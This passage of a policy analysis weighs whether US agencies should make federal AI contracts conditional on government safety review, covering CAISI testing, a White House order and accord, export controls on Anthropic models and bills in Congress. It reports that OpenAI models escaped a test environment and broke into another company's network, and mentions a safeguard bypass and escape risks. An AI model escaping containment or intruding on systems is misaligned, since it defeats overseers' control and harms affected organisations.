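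Her bill also contains a kind of pass condition for the military's own riskiest uses of AI, such as support for lethal targeting. Before the military used such a system in operations, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that testing and legal review were complete. The condition would apply to the Pentagon's use of a system, so a developer could still sell the underlying model to anyone.

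Some of the strongest support for testing came from populist conservatives. In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter organized by the group Humans First. They wanted mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems, which they compared to nuclear materials and aircraft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, told Reuters that calling for new regulations was "antithetical" to her politics, but that AI companies could not be trusted to protect the public.

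One of the signatories was Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Two days after the letter became public, his colleague Daniel Cochrane proposed using contracts for the same purpose. In *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities*, Cochrane (2026) wanted OMB to require AI companies seeking government contracts to take part in continuing safety tests and reporting. CAISI would write the tests on the advice of a presidential commission on AI and the family. The tests would check, for example, whether a model flatters or manipulates children and other vulnerable users. Private organizations would carry out evaluations before and after a system's release.

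Cochrane's proposal resembles a company-level access condition. It would cover public-facing systems, such as the chatbots that families use at home. He asked companies to cooperate with tests but did not propose a pass mark. He also wanted companies to operate in the public interest if they receive federal land, fast permits, tax breaks or loan guarantees. Conditions on those benefits could affect a developer that sells nothing to the government.

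He cited his institute's polling, in which 82% of Americans, and 90% of Trump voters, supported mandatory safety testing. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1 Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 88% of voters wanted evaluations for national security and 87% for child and family well-being. These numbers come from a group that campaigns for testing, and they don't show whether voters think a company should lose its federal contracts over a failed test.

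### The premises of the argument

The case for contract conditions rests on five premises, though none of these advocates sets out the whole argument step by step. The premises support a product-level access condition much better than the company-level pass condition at the other extreme.

| Premise | Product-level access condition | Company-level pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| The government may choose its suppliers. | Enough as it stands | The choice must extend to products outside the sale |
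| The government needs to know what it buys. | Strong support | Weak support, because it covers models the government does not buy |
| Purchasing rules can move faster than Congress. | Holds if CAISI has enough testers | Holds only once someone has written a standard |
| A test for one buyer informs all buyers. | Holds if the public uses the same model | Gives a reason to test more models, but not to bar the seller |
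| Large developers will not keep an unreviewed line of models. | Needed if the condition is to protect the public | Developers must also prefer review of every frontier model to losing federal sales |

The government already rejects AI models for reasons other than price and quality. Trump ordered agencies to buy only AI that is "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and Congress told the Pentagon to remove certain AI from its systems amid concern about Chinese-owned models, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). If agencies can refuse a model because of its politics or ownership, they can presumably also refuse one whose developer won't let the government test it.

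Those rules apply to AI the government itself would use. Under a company-level condition, whether a developer could sell the government a tool that summarizes letters would depend on how it handles a different product. Trump's March order on contractors' diversity programs is a closer precedent because it concerns a company's conduct rather than its product.

Supporters of contract conditions don't accept every use of this power either. In *ARI Warns GSA Any Lawful Use AI Procurement Stipulation Poses Grave Risks*, Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the draft GSA term that would have made models available to the government for any lawful purpose.

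**Knowing what the government buys.** Veterans Affairs has an obvious interest in whether an attacker could trick its letter summarizer into revealing medical records. As a buyer, it has less reason to care whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen, though that clearly matters to the country as a whole. The premise that the government should know what it buys therefore supports the Pentagon plan, which focuses on vulnerabilities in systems that governments use, more strongly than it supports Carson's wider list of risks.

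Advocates can extend the premise to models the government does not buy only if they show that those models affect the product it does buy. Gillibrand's bill suggests one way to show this. If thieves break into a developer's systems and steal one model, the Pentagon has reason to worry about the security of the others. That is a good argument for reports on all of a company's models, and perhaps for access to them, but a much weaker one for refusing a safe letter summarizer because another of the company's models failed a test.

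**Agencies can move faster than Congress.** GSA put its language-model clause into force less than eight months after the first draft. Lieu's bill contains a drafting reference to H.R. 6936, a bill from the previous Congress, so at least one earlier attempt had failed to become law.

But GSA did not have to set a pass mark for dangerous capabilities. Under Lieu's bill, NIST would have to study the gaps in existing testing standards, bring experts and companies together, write new standards and judge when they were ready. A pass condition would need much of the same work, even if an executive order replaced the vote in Congress. The speed advantage therefore applies mostly to access conditions, which CAISI could apply with the tests it already runs.

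A commercial developer often sells the same underlying model to agencies, businesses and the public, so every customer benefits when the developer fixes a weakness that CAISI has found. Anthropic, for example, patched holes that CAISI's testers had found. Few private customers could do this testing themselves, because a developer is unlikely to give them a version with the safeguards removed.

Other buyers benefit only if the developer acts on the findings or CAISI publishes them, and the early agreements did not provide for public transparency. Carson's public catalog would address this. Other buyers would also benefit less if a developer built a special version for the government, because tests of that version might provide little information about the one everyone else uses.

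This premise is also advocates' best reason for testing models that no agency buys, since those models can harm the public too. But the government would then be using its contracts to protect everyone as well as to choose good products. Carson and Cochrane both openly want this. That broader purpose makes their proposals more useful as safety policy but harder to defend as ordinary purchasing.

Training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer would probably rather submit its main model for review than leave it unreviewed and build a second one for federal customers. If so, even a condition that covered only the models sold to the government would lead CAISI to test the models that matter most, and the public would benefit without any rule for private sales.

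Under a product-level condition, a developer doesn't need to train a second model to avoid review of its newest one. It can sell agencies last year's model, which CAISI has reviewed, and release this year's to everyone else without a review. An agency that only wants letters summarized might not mind using the older model. The condition would then miss the newest model during the months when its risks are least understood.

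A company-level condition would end that option but give the developer a harder choice. A company that earns 2% of its revenue from federal agencies might accept a few weeks of tests on all its models to keep that business, particularly if it can release them whatever the result. It would be less likely to delay its main product for three months because CAISI wanted changes. Advocates who want to cover the newest models without asking so much of developers could therefore combine company-level coverage with an access condition, which is roughly what Cochrane proposed.

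## The case for keeping review voluntary

David Sacks objects even to schemes much weaker than Carson's. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of technology advisers. In May he persuaded Trump to drop an executive order that would have let developers choose whether to submit models for review. People who share his view think that formal review slows American companies down, and that officials can easily make a voluntary process mandatory.

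### The reasons for having no mandate

Supporters of voluntary review worry mainly about competition with China. Sacks said in June that an "FDA for AI" could cause the United States to lose the AI race, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He put the American lead at six to nine months. By that estimate, a 90-day wait before each release would use up a third to a half of the lead, and a 30-day wait would use up a ninth to a sixth.

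The real loss would probably be smaller. A developer can train its next model while reviewers test the last one, so a 30-day wait would put American releases about a month behind schedule, but the delay would not grow with each release. A contract condition also need not delay releases, since under a product-level access condition only the agency would have to wait. The concern about speed therefore applies mostly to plans like Carson's, which require approval before release.

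Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit often aligned with the tech industry, told Freifeld and colleagues that holding models back for vetting might give the country a short-term advantage but would not keep the technology from its enemies for long. He would rather Americans use the new models, partly to strengthen their defenses. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist close to Trump's circle, also resists mandatory requirements.

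Sacks accepts that some models are dangerous, and he described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon." *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline developers. He considers existing liability and fraud laws largely sufficient for now. Liability gives developers a reason to test their models, but it applies after the harm, so an agency learns nothing from it before a purchase. A hospital might also struggle to prove which model its attackers had used.

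Sacks also fears censorship. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that on a podcast released on November 7, four days after Democrats won the midterm elections, he predicted a federal AI department that would refuse to release models until developers had dealt with its concerns about misinformation. Reviewers would have no such power under an access condition, but they might under a pass condition unless the standard covered only a narrow subject such as cyberattacks. The problem wouldn't be limited to Democrats, since GSA under Trump has already made bias and truthfulness subjects of its contract tests.

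Another argument is that developers share more when nobody forces them to. Advocates for the tech industry told Freifeld and colleagues that companies were willing to work with CAISI's scientists voluntarily, and that they wanted CAISI to play a leading role. Developers already give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced. If a developer could lose federal sales because of a bad result, its lawyers would probably want it to hand over only what the contract required. That is a good reason to prefer contracts that require access for review over contracts that require a passing result. It is hard to know whether requiring access would also make developers less open, because CAISI has never been able to compel a review.

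Like Carson, Sacks has a financial connection to the industry. His firm owns stakes in SpaceX, which owns xAI, and in many AI startups, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. While he was Trump's adviser, ethics officials made the firm sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings.

### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, one of her deputies, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spent about a month preparing the order that Sacks opposed, with input from AI companies. Developers would have given the government their models 90 days before public release, and given banks and other critical infrastructure operators early access. The drafters made this voluntary and stated that nothing in the order created a licensing requirement, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP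 story in Gulf News.

The companies disagreed about the draft. OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported it, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

Trump planned to sign the order on May 21. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, officials had briefed Sacks, who indicated that he could accept it. Late on May 20, Sacks began warning that the voluntary system could become mandatory in practice and that future administrations could abuse it. He called Trump the next morning, and Trump canceled the ceremony when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reported that Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it." The Washington Post also reported last-minute calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk denied this, and Meta said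 that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation.

Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was worried about AI-led attacks on banks, then urged Trump to sign a slimmer version. Trump signed it on June 2 without a public ceremony. The period for government access in this version was up to 30 days.

The shorter review period was probably the main change won by Sacks and an official at the National Economic Council. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), relaying Axios, also credits them with the voluntary design and the language against licensing, but the May draft already had both. thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* likewise counts only one change. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day review as mandatory, contradicting both Reuters and AFP.

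The opponents had cut the review period by two-thirds before any developer had to decide whether to take part. They would probably make the same phone calls to a president who tried to make review a condition of federal contracts by executive order.

### The senators' complaint and the unpublished framework

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to require Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on June 30. In the meantime, OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration.

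Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly complained about these events in a letter of August 3 (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that the security concerns might be real, but objected that even justified interventions do harm when the process is "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable." They argued that if the government can cut off an American model without notice, customers may choose Chinese models instead. They pointed out that a Chinese lab's stock price roughly doubled after the June 12 suspension, though stock prices move for many reasons.

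The senators asked nine questions, including what standards the administration used to judge a model, which legal powers it relied on, and how a company could appeal. They wanted answers within 30 days.

The closest thing to a public reply came that week, when an unnamed White House official explained why the administration would not publish its new testing framework. The official told Axios that information does not have to be released just because it is unclassified, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. The official added that the administration had finished the framework on time and was working with far more companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The official's remarks gave the senators no information about what the standards were or how to appeal.

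Those three companies had commented on a draft of the framework. But neither they nor Meta had seen the details of the finished version before the White House briefing on August 4, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), in the Chinese outlet Yicai, reported that more than ten companies attended. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

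The secrecy of this voluntary scheme burdens small companies, which is what opponents of a mandate often say a mandate would do. Companies that the White House did not brief must decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. Carson's group, ARI (2026), warned in its September letter to Trump that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench their models. The R Street Institute, a libertarian group, also signed the letter.

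### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late summer, Demis Hassabis of Google proposed a different kind of oversight to the White House, an industry-funded body that would set standards for AI, much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority oversees brokerage firms. Many executives liked the idea, according to Mint, but Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Trump that they did not. They worried about who would run it and feared that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up. Vice President JD Vance was also suspicious of AI companies asking for regulation, which he said felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse."

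New rules often favor large companies, which can better afford to comply. However, the worry about who controls the reviewer applies more to a body that AI companies fund than to CAISI, a government office.

On September 29, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments:

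- Internal controls to monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and any attempt by a model to break into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

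The signatories did not ask Congress to put these commitments into law now, though they allowed that it might make sense "over time."

The Accord could catch problems that a review shortly before release would miss. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network. Controls during training might prevent an accident of that kind, but a contract condition based on CAISI's tests of the finished model would not, because CAISI would run those tests months later.

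But an agency learns little from the Accord about a model it wants to buy. Each company hires its own auditor, and the companies plan to meet regularly to write the standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the government does not appoint an auditor or specify a common testing method. CAISI's tests are more useful to a buyer because the tester does not work for the seller. Microsoft, which has agreed to CAISI testing, is not one of the Accord's six signatories.

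Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. They are to consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The report is due on February 1, 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement, or about two weeks later if they run from mid-October, when the Force started work.

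The Force has already told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its members met the six companies on December 3 and set the first dates under the Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so it is too early to judge whether the companies will keep their commitments.

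### What contractors told GSA

The best evidence on the burden of purchase terms comes from comments on the June draft of GSA's AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes them. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it did not control. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the draft, partly because it said the terms were incompatible with normal commercial practice.

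The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, said its members could not guarantee that a model was neutral, stop its provider from having people review content, or make the provider disclose as many of the model's intermediate steps as GSA wanted. The coalition warned of a "chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI. Some companies said they might have to seek government work outside GSA, which would leave agencies that buy through its catalog with fewer models to choose from.

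Nvidia objected that the draft would shut open models out of government contracting. The draft required contractors to pass duties down to the models' publishers, who may have no relationship with the government and never see its data, and so could not carry out those duties. Nvidia also cited a July letter in which more than 230 companies defended open models, partly because customers can run them without depending on a single provider.

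These were predictions from companies that wanted easier terms, and GSA later narrowed several of the duties. A review clause would still leave resellers dependent on developers, as GSA's draft did. But it would not require a contractor to promise neutrality or disclose a model's intermediate steps.

Nvidia's objection is also weaker against an access condition, because CAISI can test an open model without the publisher's help. But the White House framework covers only closed models for now, so if a contract required review under it, no open model could qualify without an exemption.

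### Whether developers cooperate, and whether they could refuse

Participation so far is the best evidence for the voluntary approach. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models for several years, and no major developer is publicly known to have refused or delayed a review. If that continues, a contract condition would add little for the five companies that have agreements with CAISI.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether developers submit their models for review, because nobody publishes a list of those submitted or held back. A refusal could therefore go unnoticed. Companies can also limit a review without refusing it, as some tried to do when they asked for 14 days instead of 90.

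It is also unclear how free developers are to refuse. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the White House was running a "soft compliance system." In her view, a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk.

The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the pressure to build more gradually. It argues that voluntary frameworks tend to become the expected standard of care when most of an industry takes part, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure or reputational damage. It cites California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state as an example of how standards written for one purpose can shape a wider market.

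The events of June support Ji's view, but the government used export controls, not its power as a customer, against Anthropic. There is not yet good evidence that agencies favor reviewed models when they buy. Still, a developer with large federal sales would presumably hesitate to refuse a government request.

Some opponents of regulation dislike Trump's crackdown on AI. Executives who had backed his deregulation now call the ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden proposed, according to Politico reporting cited in Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026). In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), R Street fellow Adam Thierer worried about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors".

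Sacks warned in May that a voluntary review could become mandatory in practice. If he was right, developers are already under pressure to accept review on terms that most of them cannot read. With a published access condition, they would at least know what they had to hand over and what they would lose by refusing. But the Commerce Department would keep its export control powers, so a developer could meet the condition and still have its model shut off the next day.

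## The case for a law that binds every developer

A developer that sells nothing to the government can ignore a contract condition, but a criminal can still buy its model and use it to try to attack a hospital. Some advocates therefore want Congress to make review compulsory for every frontier developer. They argue that a contract condition is at best a stopgap, because only a statute can establish who reviews a model, what happens if it fails and how the company can appeal.

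### Two plans for compulsory review

The simpler plan comes from Third Way, a center-left think tank. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) proposed that anyone who wants to release a frontier model in the United States should first have to get an independent assessment of whether it is safe to release. A model that fails would stay off the market. Operators of critical infrastructure would get approved models first, and testing would continue after release. Decisions to block a model would be limited in time and reversible as far as possible.

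Sexton leaves open who would decide. One candidate is CAISI, which could use classified information more easily than a private company could. But government agencies can be slow, and a White House could pressure CAISI for reasons other than safety. The other is an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor that the government licenses. An IVO would be less exposed to White House pressure, but developers would pay it, so it might approve whatever they submit. Either way, Sexton wants Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

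He does not set a penalty for releasing a model without approval or describe how a developer could appeal to a court. He also compares models to cars, which he says the government vets before they reach the public. But American carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and regulators check afterwards.

Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed something closer to the car system in its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The proposal would cover a developer that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Requiring both makes it narrower than Carson's May letter, under which either spending or revenue was enough.

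Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- models that escape human control

The framework would explain how the developer tests for each risk, which results it must respond to and when it tells the government. A federal regulator, perhaps in the Commerce Department, would set minimum standards for these frameworks. It would update the standards on a fixed schedule but could never lower the required margin of safety.

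Government examiners would then test the models and inspect the developer's practices, much as standing Federal Reserve teams examine the largest banks. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to hold back any model that can break into hospital networks. If examiners find that the developer released such a model anyway, it would face a penalty for breaking its framework. If the developer had left that danger out of its framework, the examiners would find the framework inadequate. Accredited private auditors might later help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but the government would always judge whether a framework is good enough.

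If a model posed a danger that the standards missed, named senior officials could order its developer to stop work on it or withdraw it. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would then rule quickly on whether there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would stay in force until the ruling, but would lapse if the court took too long.

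Under ARI's proposal, if examiners and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer would have to halt until they settle the matter. This would give examiners much of the power they would have under a pass condition, although ARI does not ask for the routine "greenlight" that Carson wanted in May.

The blueprint also covers models that a developer uses only inside the company, which a review before public release would miss. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their AI research they have automated, and report any major change within four business days. ARI does not say how large the penalties should be. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

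### What the bills would compel

Most of the bills in Congress are weaker than either plan on the central question of whether a developer must let the government test its models.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the bill would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it for fiscal 2027 to 2029, though Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. CAISI would evaluate AI systems, but its standards would be voluntary. Other parts of the draft are compulsory. Large developers would have to report serious safety incidents, and according to LawAI, a legal research group, section 112 would have CAISI run a system in which private auditors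 regularly assess how well companies reduce their risks.

On July 23 the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill built on that draft. Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments among the bill's requirements, with duties that depend on the developer's size. An auditor that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. The bill's text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "imminent" only as "present or impending," which leaves the secretary plenty of discretion. Sexton mainly objects that the bill would not require anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public.

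Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar considered going further, with a Senate bill that would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to test models with government experts, which would come close to making government access a legal requirement. The negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

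The Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senator Maria Cantwell and three colleagues introduced on February 26, would also write CAISI into law. MeriTalk reported that the bill provides for voluntary standards, new assessment tools and testing. It would not require anyone to submit a model.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a stricter requirement than that. Once CAISI has the staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

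In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objected that this rule would bind developers least when CAISI is busiest. She suggested a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission. She also pointed out that publishing a warning does not prevent a model's release, and that suing a developer does not undo a catastrophe. Her objection is strongest for the gravest risks. A published finding may put enough pressure on a developer to fix a weakness that it can patch in a week.

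Anthropic shared its own draft bill with members of Congress this autumn. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered outside evaluators would regularly review each large developer and its models. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model.

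| Bill or draft | Must developers submit to review? | Could the government stop a model? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Private audits of safety practices, but no compulsory CAISI test | The public summaries describe no decision before release | Discussion draft, partly carried into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Private audits | Yes, by emergency order | In House committee, with Trahan rewriting it |
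| Senate draft | Unsettled | Yes, with a challenge in federal court | No published text; talks stalled in September |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | No | No | Introduced, not enacted |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes, by CAISI | No | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes, by outside evaluators | Yes, if a judge agrees | Shared privately with Congress |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest bill in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and require government approval before developers deploy other advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that some reckless violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill was still in committee in early November.

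The Senate talks had stalled by September 29, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a bill before the election. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

The next Congress will be friendlier to regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Lawmakers also have no clear consensus on the core ideas for a bill, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*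 (December 4, 2026). Nat Purser, whose organization supports compulsory audits, nevertheless told the news agency that she saw "real dealmaking potential."

### Compulsion under existing laws

Presidents have twice used older laws to compel AI developers to do something. Neither attempt produced a system of review.

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require companies training the largest models to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their own safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to collect these reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when Biden left office. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

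Biden's order required developers to report the results of their own tests to the government, but not to give it access to their models. The Act's text also covers inspections of a company's records and property, so a president might argue that it extends to testing a model, but Biden did not try this.

The Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive arrived on June 12 and gave no specific details of the security concern. Secretary Lutnick signed the directive as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export license.

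The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* names the same two provisions. Lutnick therefore did not rely on the Defense Production Act or on the government's power as a buyer.

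Export controls are a poor substitute for a review law. Lutnick's letter restricted only foreign nationals' access, so a developer able to check its users' nationality could presumably have kept serving Americans.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown found no earlier case of the department treating a model itself as controlled technology. The department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or code. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now.

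In a June 18 letter, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the legal and factual basis for the directive. They also asked whether he had followed the statute's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The Commerce Department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but the department dropped the license requirement on June 30, which may leave a court little to decide.

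The suspension of Fable matters to both sides of the debate over compulsory review, because a review before release neither settled whether the model was safe nor protected Anthropic from a sudden order. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others. Another company then told officials about a way around those safeguards. According to Sexton, these officials had not taken part in the earlier evaluations. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

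Under ARI's plan, the government would have had to go to court by the evening of June 15 or let the order lapse. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts." Its draft bill would bar every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. Without such a limit, a review law might still let the government use export controls to avoid the courts.

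### What supporters of contracts can reply

Supporters of contract conditions can accept most of this and still want to start with contracts, because a statute may take years to pass and more years to work. Khan points to a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, the government had still not settled which incidents operators must report. Methods for measuring whether a model might escape control are even less developed. A pass condition in a contract would face the same delay, but an access condition would not.

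A federal law might also remove protections that already exist. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before CAISI has its new methods, there could be a period with no working rules. A contract condition for federal sales could operate alongside California's law, which is already in force.

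Congress can require review without overriding stricter state laws. Under ARI's blueprint, complying with the federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal one covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal law, according to Politico reporting that Lau and colleagues cite. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, so a bill without broad preemption may lose Republican votes.

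A statute could also use contracts as one of its penalties. OpenAI's blueprint would create a general duty to submit models to CAISI and would also prohibit agencies from buying products for sensitive work if they rely on unevaluated frontier models. Congress could also authorize the seller's certification that GSA's rules now restrict, and it could go further by barring a developer that refuses review from all federal sales. But developers with few federal customers would lose little from such a ban, so the law would still need fines or court orders.

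An access condition would complement a statute. Under the condition, CAISI would gain experience with more developers, and Congress could see how long reviews take and what they find before making them compulsory. Once a law required every developer to give access, agencies could drop the condition or keep it as an extra penalty.

A pass condition fits less well. Agencies would have to create a standard and an appeals process that Congress might soon replace. Under a law like ARI's, a developer could lawfully release to the public a model that it could not sell to Veterans Affairs. Contract reviews would also occupy testers CAISI needs in order to prepare for its larger job. If a contract condition seemed to be working, some lawmakers would probably argue that no law was needed.

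The contract route is faster only if the president wants it. Trump dropped one voluntary order because he disliked parts of it, and he could refuse to create a contract condition as easily as he could veto a bill. Congress might overcome a president's opposition by putting a review condition for military contracts in the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Lawmakers were trying to attach limits on chip exports to this year's bill. A review condition in the bill would cover only companies that sell to the Pentagon, but a later president could not cancel it with an executive order.

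## The objection that contract power becomes coercion

An official who can stop agencies from buying a developer's models can use that power to make demands unrelated to safety. Suppose CAISI's testers notice that the model behind a Veterans Affairs letter summarizer refuses to help track political protesters. The refusal endangers nobody, but an official who wanted the tracking done could call it a defect and hold up the sale until the developer removed it.

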